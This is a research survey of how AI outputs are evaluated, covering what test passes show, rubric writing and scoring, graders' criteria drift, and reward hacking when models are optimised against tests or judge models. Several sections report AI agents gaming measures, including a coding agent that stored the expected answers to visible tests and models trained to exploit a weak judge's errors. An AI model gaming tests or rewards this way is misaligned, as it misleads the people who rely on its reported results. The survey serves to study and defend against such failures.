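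*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many novices completed laboratory work. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with access to language models had finished a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so counting only finished work may hide a modest benefit.

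### What a pass is good for

Passing a test shows that the work met the test's requirements on the inputs tested. How much more a person can infer depends on who wrote the test and how that person plans to use the work.

METR's averages suggest that out of 100 code changes an agent writes, about 58 pass the tests and maintainers would merge about 23. If all 23 are among those that passed, as METR assumed, a passing change has a 39% chance of being acceptable, compared with 23% for an untested change. The tests save a maintainer from reading the 42 that fail, but anyone who merged the other 58 unread would add more changes that maintainers would reject than accept. Newer models would presumably do better, though maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes.

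Test scores are a little more reliable for choosing between models, since the same flaws affect every model. METR itself says benchmarks remain useful for such comparisons. But a lead of a few points means little if stronger tests can move the top agent to fifth place, or if one model was exposed to more of the answers.

In everyday work, a pass is often weaker evidence than it is on SWE-bench. The benchmark's tests come from people who had already solved the problem, but an agent working on a new bug may write its own. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had made it faster. When the researchers measured the speed of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse.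 Maintainers had accepted all 30, so even an expert's approval can be a poor proxy for the result.

FrontierCode guards against empty tests by running the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail. Anyone can do the same with the login fix. The old page lets people in without a password, so a test for empty passwords should fail there, and one that passes isn't testing for the bug.

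## Can the criteria be settled before the output is seen?

Evaluators often use a rubric to grade work that no program can test, such as a reply to a worried parent. A person or a language model marks the rubric's weighted criteria one by one. Some people want the rubric finished before anyone reads an answer, but studies of how people grade suggest that this is difficult.

### Writing a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models reply to questions about health. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Physicians wrote the criteria, and 262 of them worked on the project.

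Suppose a parent asks what to give a two-year-old with a fever. "The reply gives good safety advice" is a poor criterion, because two judges could disagree about what counts as good. "The reply tells the parent to get urgent help if the child is hard to wake" is much easier to mark. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) says that a criterion should state exactly what passes, test only one requirement, and make sense without outside references or the other criteria. A criterion about the right dose should therefore include the dose.

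Someone also has to decide how many criteria to write. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases, physicians found that short rubrics missed important content and long ones spread the marks over minor details, so they settled on 30 criteria per case. Other physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. A good answer can therefore score low on a long rubric because it is brief.

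Experts can also write criteria that are wrong. *Position* (2026) compares the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria left after setting aside 150 on matters such as formatting, the guidelines support 881, contradict 28 and do not address 67. For the other 9, they state that evidence or consensus is lacking. A language model did most of this checking, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so the number of contradictions is uncertain.

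### Adding up the marks

Some criteria describe things an answer should do, and others describe mistakes, which have negative weights. One way to combine them gives credit both for doing the right things and for avoiding the mistakes:

score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of mistakes avoided) ÷ (total weight, ignoring minus signs)

HealthBench instead subtracts points for mistakes and divides by the positive weights alone, a formula that Tkachenko and colleagues also use. Here are both formulas for an invented reply to the parent:

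| Criterion | Weight | Reply | Credit for avoiding mistakes | HealthBench formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent help if the child is hard to wake | +5 | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the child's weight before suggesting a dose | +3 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | Avoided | 4 | 0 |
| Score | | | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 |

A blank reply makes no mistakes, so it scores 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, by the first formula and zero by HealthBench's. If the reply in the table had also recommended aspirin, it would have scored 0.42 by the first formula and 0.125 by HealthBench's.

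For any single request, the two formulas rank answers the same way. With these weights, the first score is always (8 × the HealthBench score + 4) ÷ 12. But the formulas can rank models differently when evaluators average scores over many requests. Suppose the rubric for one request has no penalties, and the rubric for another has penalties as large as its positive weights. Earning another half of the positive weight raises the HealthBench score by 0.5 on either request. Under the formula that gives credit for avoiding mistakes, the same improvement raises the score by 0.5 on the request without penalties but by only 0.25 on the other.

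### Marking each criterion

Evaluators often show the judge one criterion at a time, so that it can't excuse a missing warning because the rest of the answer was good. Even then, experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that physicians gave to answers on 34 widely used criteria. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, compared with about 35% if they had marked at random with the same pass rate (about 77%). The benchmark's automatic judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

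Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. When the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators could reduce some disagreement by writing more complete questions, but ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of the variation. Which criterion the physicians were marking explained little more, so better wording probably can't remove most of the disagreement.

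A language model's marks may also depend little on the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers also inspected them by hand. If a judge mostly responds to how good an answer seems overall, its marks are closer to a general impression than to a check against the criteria, even when the rubric is carefully written.

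### Criteria an answer must meet

Adding up points allows an answer to make up for a serious failure with many small successes. KWBench, a set of 223 professional tasks, prevents this by making some criteria mandatory, as FrontierCode does. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, gives zero to an answer that fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise,

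score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78.

One task is to write a performance improvement plan, a formal set of goals an employee must meet, for a talented engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. According to the files, the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who understands three critical systems. A conventional plan might require the engineer to take part in code reviews and collect feedback from colleagues. In a lawsuit, the engineer could argue that the colleagues had refused to cooperate or were biased. The mandatory criteria therefore require goals the engineer can meet alone and rule out feedback from colleagues. All the leading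 models Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

KWBench gives some support to writing criteria first. Its criteria came from mistakes that the designers predicted before testing any model, and the models then made many of them. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria, so an ordinary point total would have given them considerable credit. However, several language models drafted the rubrics and Maloo alone made the final selection, so some mandatory criteria may reject approaches that other professionals would defend.

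The rule also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that answers meet, and its errors are independent. An answer that met all five mandatory criteria would still have about a 23% chance of scoring zero (1 − 0.95^5).

### When graders change their minds

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents the main challenge to writing criteria before seeing the output. In the study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that helps users write criteria and turn them into automatic checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced the outputs by listing up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants could write criteria, accept suggestions from a language model, or start by marking outputs good or bad. They had up to 40 minutes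 and talked through their decisions as they worked.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. They argue that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

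The participants changed their criteria in different ways. The model had been instructed not to extract hashtags, and some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant had to decide whether that was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The output had revealed a case the specification didn't cover. Two other participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require this of only most entities. They may have realised the original rule was too strict, but they may also have lowered the standard to fit the model.

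Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for longer, because new outputs can always raise new questions. They compare graders with courts, where the standard may never be fully settled because new cases keep arriving. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it", which reminded the researchers of a US Supreme Court justice's opinion in a 1964 obscenity case. They also cite the legal scholar Gewirtz, who argues that such judgements need not be irrational, and that judges can reasonably give the best answer they have and keep thinking.

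The comparison is a good argument for letting standards develop, but a weaker one against writing them down first. Criminal law, for instance, generally requires legislatures to define an offence before the state can punish anyone for it. A grader who changes the criteria partway through also judges earlier and later outputs by different standards, which is why Shankar and colleagues suggest reassessing the earlier ones after a change.

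The study shows that drift happens, but nine people and one task are too few to show that it is unavoidable. Someone who had thought about hashtags for longer might have written the Nike rule before seeing any output. Even so, the idea has influenced later tools. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one, Attune, which derives its scoring criteria from outputs instead of requiring users to state them upfront.

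### Discovery or anchoring?

A person who has just read an answer may treat its features as the standard, an effect called anchoring. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* that anchoring explains some of the drift. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for three requests each. Participants spent about 10 minutes on criteria for each request before seeing any answers, then read three answers and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

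Before seeing answers, the experts drew on their professional knowledge to write criteria. The dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. After seeing the answers, they paid more attention to presentation. The average number of criteria per dietitian about whether an answer was understandable rose from 0 to 4.2, while the number about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

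Some of the new criteria corrected real problems. One dietitian ruled out two diets after reading an answer that recommended them. But others described whatever an answer happened to contain. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give their verdict right away. The criteria written by the experts, the other participants and the language models also became more alike after they read the answers, as one would expect if the answers had anchored them all. The language models mostly described what the answers already contained and didn't add criteria for missing or mistaken content.

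The study can't show how much of the change was anchoring. No group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from the additional time. Everyone working on a given request also saw the same three answers. A better test would randomly give people different sets of answers. If those who saw bullet points required them and those who saw plain paragraphs didn't, that would be strong evidence of anchoring.

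Szymanski and colleagues cite advice that teachers should write rubrics before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that instructors change their rubrics as they mark. These are compatible, since the first is a recommendation and the second describes what people do. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria first and, if time allows, revisit them after seeing answers to look for errors and omissions.

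### What experts can't put into words

Experts may also be unable to state all their criteria, whether or not they have seen the outputs. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert's scores. In one version they gave it information about the expert's background, and in another they added the expert's own description of how they scored the proposals.

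Adding the experts' descriptions of how they judged made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and more accurate for only one. The descriptions may not have captured how the experts judged, although a stronger model might have made better use of them. The experts had already scored the proposals when they wrote the descriptions, so a lack of work to look at can't explain the result. The descriptions may have been partly explanations they came up with afterwards. People's stated criteria may therefore not match their judgements, even when they state them after grading.

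The experts' judgements also changed. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by one. These shares are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests the sample was small. Still, if an expert's scores change that much, even a perfect description of how they judged the first time may not match their judgements well three months later.

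### Draft, freeze, then grade

Evaluators can learn from sample outputs and still settle the criteria before they see the outputs they will score. They draft criteria, test them on the sample and revise them, then freeze the rubric and grade a separate set of outputs. They may still relax a rule by mistake after seeing the sample, but they can't relax it further to suit the outputs they are grading.

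Several projects do part of this. IBM's EvalAssist tool lets people refine their criteria on a small part of a dataset before applying them to all of it. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested it with 15 practitioners and recommend showing users varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific. If the full dataset includes the outputs used for drafting, evaluators should also report the score without them. Zheng and colleagues used their automatic judge to score models only after physicians had finished the rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues have a language model write rubrics using sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, then assess the rubrics on separate answers.

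The sample must be large enough to reveal the important problems. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A random sample of that size has about a 36% chance of missing a problem that appears in 5% of outputs. With 60 examples, the chance falls to about 5%. The outputs should also come from several systems, because a rubric based on one model's mistakes may be too lenient towards other models' mistakes.

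Scientists use a similar safeguard called preregistration. They publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data, so readers can tell whether they tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. They can explore a pilot sample first, as long as they test what they find on new data. They can also change the plan if they disclose the changes. An evaluator who discovers a serious omission after freezing the rubric can likewise add a criterion, regrade every output, and publish the scores under both the old and new rubrics.

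But a preregistered study normally ends, while evaluators may use a rubric for years, on models that make mistakes the drafting sample didn't contain. Developers also train models to satisfy rubrics, which the next section covers. So an old rubric may need revision, and evaluators must then regrade earlier models before comparing them with new ones.

Freezing the wording of the criteria doesn't stop graders from becoming stricter or more lenient. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a correction. People rated research ideas in two rounds, and one idea appeared in both. If someone gave that idea a 4 the first time and a 5 the second, the researchers subtracted one point from each of that person's other second-round ratings. A correction based on one repeated item is noisy, so repeating several would be better.

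### Checking the rubric itself

Evaluators can find many faults in a rubric by comparing it with the request, before they have any answers to grade. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the data company Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison sort these faults into nine types. The examples are theirs, some slightly simplified.

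| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either. |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the judge doesn't get the right totals. |
| Several requirements in one | A single ten-point item covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and interest. |
| Missing criteria | The request is for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar. |
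| Rigidity | A program must use one particular software library, although others would work. |
| Redundancy | Separate items reward "clear writing" and "clarity of prose". |
| Misalignment | A haiku must include five academic citations. |
| Hackability | An answer earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not. |
| Miscalibrated weighting | In a decision memo, the correct filename earns five points and the right recommendation one. |

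The researchers developed the list by studying 85 rubrics. Three experts began by writing free-form criticisms, and GPT-5.2 suggested ways to group them. The experts revised the groups over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new types of fault. They therefore settled their categories by looking at examples, much as Shankar's participants did.

To test whether measurements could identify the faults, Aich and colleagues damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts. For each of the first eight faults, they made a version of every rubric with that fault in half its criteria, which gave 480 versions. They made another 240 with lighter or heavier damage. Language models helped calculate 17 measures of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were and how much they overlapped. A simple statistical model used the changes in these measures to identify the fault, and it was right for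 75.0% of the 480 versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time. The comparison was unfair to Claude because the statistical model used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude was given only one version. Claude's test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, and it correctly labelled only 18% of those as sound. On the damaged ones alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%. Someone checking a new rubric has no perfect original to compare it with, so the 75% figure probably overstates how well the statistical method would work in practice.

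The researchers separately tested how the criteria were weighted. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the votes allowed the criteria to be ranked in 48 rubrics. In 10 of these, the people who wrote the rubrics had tended to give more weight to criteria the panel judged less essential. Real experts might have disagreed with the panel, so these 10 rubrics may not all be wrong.

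A rubric can also give each essential criterion too little weight, even when the order is right. In the example about the feverish child, a reply that failed only the +3 criterion kept 75% of the score. Across the 60 original rubrics, a reply that failed only the lightest essential criterion would keep an average of 95% of the score. KWBench's mandatory criteria avoid this problem.

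## What happens when a system is optimised against the measure

A poorly weighted rubric does limited harm if people use it once to compare existing answers. It can do much more harm when a developer trains a model to score well on it, or runs an agent repeatedly and keeps the highest-scoring result. Both methods optimise against the measure and so create the pressure that Goodhart's law describes.

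An invented set of software tests shows how a measure can rank systems well and still fail under this pressure. Honest programs pass between 60% and 95% of the tests, and better programs pass more. But one attempt in a hundred contains a shortcut that passes every test without doing the job. Someone who compares single attempts by different agents will seldom go wrong, since 99% of the scores come from honest programs. If a developer instead runs one agent 100 times and keeps the program with the highest score, the chance that it contains a shortcut is

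1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The tests are the same in both cases. Training adds to the problem, because it makes whatever scored well more common in later attempts.

### Features that work only on their own

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, measured the problem in coding agents by giving each task two sets of tests. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent must build a complete program. The smallest is a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

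The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run while it works. Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. An average of 93 held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the features, for example in a query that joins two tables and groups the result. The specification says that the features must work together, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. The main result is the difference between the two scores:

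gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In about 2,000 runs with models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised the repeated attempts.

The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, the fit accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Part of the trend may also come from larger programs having fewer tests per line, since the short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code and the long ones 54 for 45,600.

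In the most extreme case, an agent had to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that instead stored the expected results of the visible tests. The search procedure selected this version because it passed more of the visible tests (97%), even though it passed none of the held-out ones.

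Most failures were less blatant. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Agents that repair existing software also fit their code to the visible tests, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026).

### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, arguing that an agent that followed the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that tried honestly and wasn't good enough would have a gap too.

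Much of the researchers' own evidence fits this objection. Weaker models had larger gaps, even though they passed almost as many visible tests as stronger ones, as one would expect if they could write each feature but couldn't make them work together. The researchers found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs, and they write that the database failure was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

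They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. SpecBench wasn't used in its development, so it couldn't have been written to game the visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of those tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. In most of its failures, it accepted a faulty program that it should have rejected. The 14.5-point gap arose because the tests that guided its development contained only valid programs.

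One way to separate gaming from inability is to show agents some tests that combine features. If they could do the work but had no reason to, the gap should shrink. It fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Even the fall on the database task is ambiguous, because the gap also shrinks when the visible score drops. The mix of gaming and inability probably differs from task to task.

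An earlier study by the same team gives better evidence that optimisation itself does damage. Three models tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. They could see how fast each program ran alone, but the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The models hadn't become less able, so the extra optimisation must have widened the gap.

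The cause of the SpecBench gap hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the code, because the visible tests overstated the code's quality either way. But the gap is much too high an estimate of how often agents cheat.

### Training against a judge

Rubrics have the same weakness, and a language model that marks answers against them adds its own errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's errors from the rubric's. Rubric-based training works like RLHF, except that the reward comes from a judge model that marks several answers to each question against a rubric. The researchers mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions.

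The training used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria but did not influence the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

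Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel judges reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate cautious.

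| Exploitation rate | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong training judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A careless judge makes mistakes even when nothing exploits them, so gaming does not explain all of the initial error rates. The rise in those rates is better evidence of gaming, but they could rise without any increase in the number of errors. If the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria at every check while genuine gains fall from 60 to 20, the share of new credits that are wrong rises from 40% to 67%.

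Scores on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, suggest that the answers did get worse. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the training judge's marks kept improving. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6%. When the researchers trained larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

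The judges made three kinds of error, in similar numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but didn't state, and accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. The first kind made up 36% of the errors, which supports the advice to put only one requirement in each criterion. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

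Before the training, the two judges had seemed more alike. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's marks with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. A developer could easily have considered the weak judge good enough, since it was cheaper. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the strong judge, so some of the strong judge's supposed errors may have been the panel's.

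### A better judge with the same rubric

Even with the strong judge, training made the medical answers worse by another measure. When the panel's models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same models compared answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
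|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved the model on the kind of criteria that carried most of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to its total score. Its results on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the total by less than 0.2 points.

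The judges who worked without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's and contained more false claims, mostly because they made more claims. Meeting more of the criteria that reward content had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. A reader who wanted a thorough answer might therefore have been less critical than these judges.

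The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where penalties carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. That fits the researchers' explanation, although they didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with a different model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model marked both. The paper attributes the reversal to the way rubrics add up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about urgent care, and it is far easier to learn. In one of the trained model's answers, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000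 characters.

Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the second score, so length alone can't explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. This grouping is a milder version of KWBench's mandatory criteria. The recovery shows that adding up points for separate criteria causes some of the loss. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues suspect could explain much of the rest.

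### Six defences

Evaluators and developers have tried several ways to detect or reduce these failures:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Memorised answers and features that work only alone | Requirements that neither set of tests covers |
| Judges from other model families | Mistakes peculiar to the training judge | Mistakes the judges share, and faults in the rubric |
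| Criteria for what must be absent | Faults that somebody named in advance | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Varying the criteria during training | Habits that satisfy a few generic criteria | Qualities missing from the whole rubric |
| Grading the whole answer | Qualities the rubric leaves out | Whatever these judges overlook |
| Audits of passing runs | Passes that an agent got without doing the task | Good work that failed the tests |

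### Held-out tests and other judges

Held-out tests reveal a gap but don't stop an agent from creating one. They also must not be used in the optimisation. A team that scores 50 versions of an agent on its held-out tests and releases the best has started to optimise against those tests and needs a fresh set for the final measurement.

In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues tried a less demanding safeguard, having the agent review its own work for signs of gaming. On the graphics-chip tasks, the best setting cut the share of visible improvements that brought no real improvement from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, the same setting raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

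Judges from other model families can check rubric scores, much as held-out tests check software. In Mahmoud's experiment, a panel of such judges exposed the weak judge's errors while the scores that judge gave were still rising. But the panel used the same rubric, so it couldn't detect what the rubric left out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using a training judge from a different model family didn't remove the loss either.

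Good judges are also expensive to run on every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rose as the model learned the rubrics' criteria during training, and in all four main runs it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use the peak in likelihood to decide when to stop training. It wouldn't reveal a faulty rubric, because a model can learn a bad rubric as thoroughly as a good one.

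### Criteria for what must be absent

If rubrics reward content and seldom penalise faults, the obvious remedy is to add penalties, but these would have to target the faults that actually occur. Giving more weight to the existing penalties would have done little in Mahmoud's experiment. Even if they had carried half the weight, the trained model's score would still have risen by about 6 points, because they measured little of the damage. The model's conciseness halved, while its results on the existing penalties fell by only two percentage points.

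*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested something close to this. Its method groups the criteria and gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's points. Before any training, the researchers inserted an unnecessary high-risk medical test into a set of answers, which raised the ordinary rubric score by 0.3 points and lowered the new score by 5.8. A model trained with the new method scored 36.8 on the physicians' separate criteria, compared with 26.0 for one trained with ordinary rubrics. Both scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

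In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubric criteria from five viewpoints, including those of a user, an expert and a teacher, to find faults that one rubric writer would overlook. For a request to analyse every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the usual kind of rubric rewarded covering them all, while the combined rubric rewarded admitting that this was impractical and avoiding unverifiable claims. A model trained on the combined rubrics scored 3.4 points higher on HealthBench's hardest questions than one trained on the best single-viewpoint rubrics. All five viewpoints came from the same model, though, so they may share its blind spots.

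### Rubric Dropout

A model trained on the same criteria at every step can learn a habit that satisfies one of them in every answer, such as opening with a tidy summary to earn credit for being "well-organised". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to discourage such habits by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria at that step, so their scores remain comparable.

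Dropping criteria doesn't change which answers score highest on average. If every criterion counts half the time, each contributes half as much to the average score, so their relative weights stay the same. Dropping criteria does change how regularly each kind of answer wins. An answer that beats the others on one criterion has an advantage only when that criterion counts, while an answer that is better on many criteria wins almost every time. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

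GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge at about 20 times the price, also marked the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical model peaked near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%.

| Stronger judge's score, largest model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
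|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped much more. The model trained without dropout had a peak science score ten points above the dropout model's average late in training. But a developer needs a stronger judge or some other warning sign to find that moment.

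The gains in medicine are less certain than those in science. The largest, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout. When Yang and colleagues repeated the run with dropout, the model scored 23.1%. They ran most other settings only once.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) provide some independent support in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. In their tests on chat, science and medicine, dropout raised late-training scores by 1.3 to 4.2 points. They also found that a model's total rubric score could rise while its score for conciseness fell, because conciseness carried little weight. Giving each broad quality equal influence worked better than dropout in chat and science, and about as well in medicine.

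Duplicated criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each version has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which generally helped a little more. But dropout can't add a quality the rubric doesn't mention. That requires changing the rubric, either before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or during training in response to the model's mistakes, as in *MetaRubric* (2026).

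### Grading the whole answer

Judges who compare whole answers can notice padding or a buried warning even if no criterion mentions it. This is how Mahmoud and colleagues discovered that a rising rubric score had come with worse answers. The difficulty is knowing which judge to believe. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two models to compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric:

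| Share of comparisons won by the untrained model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

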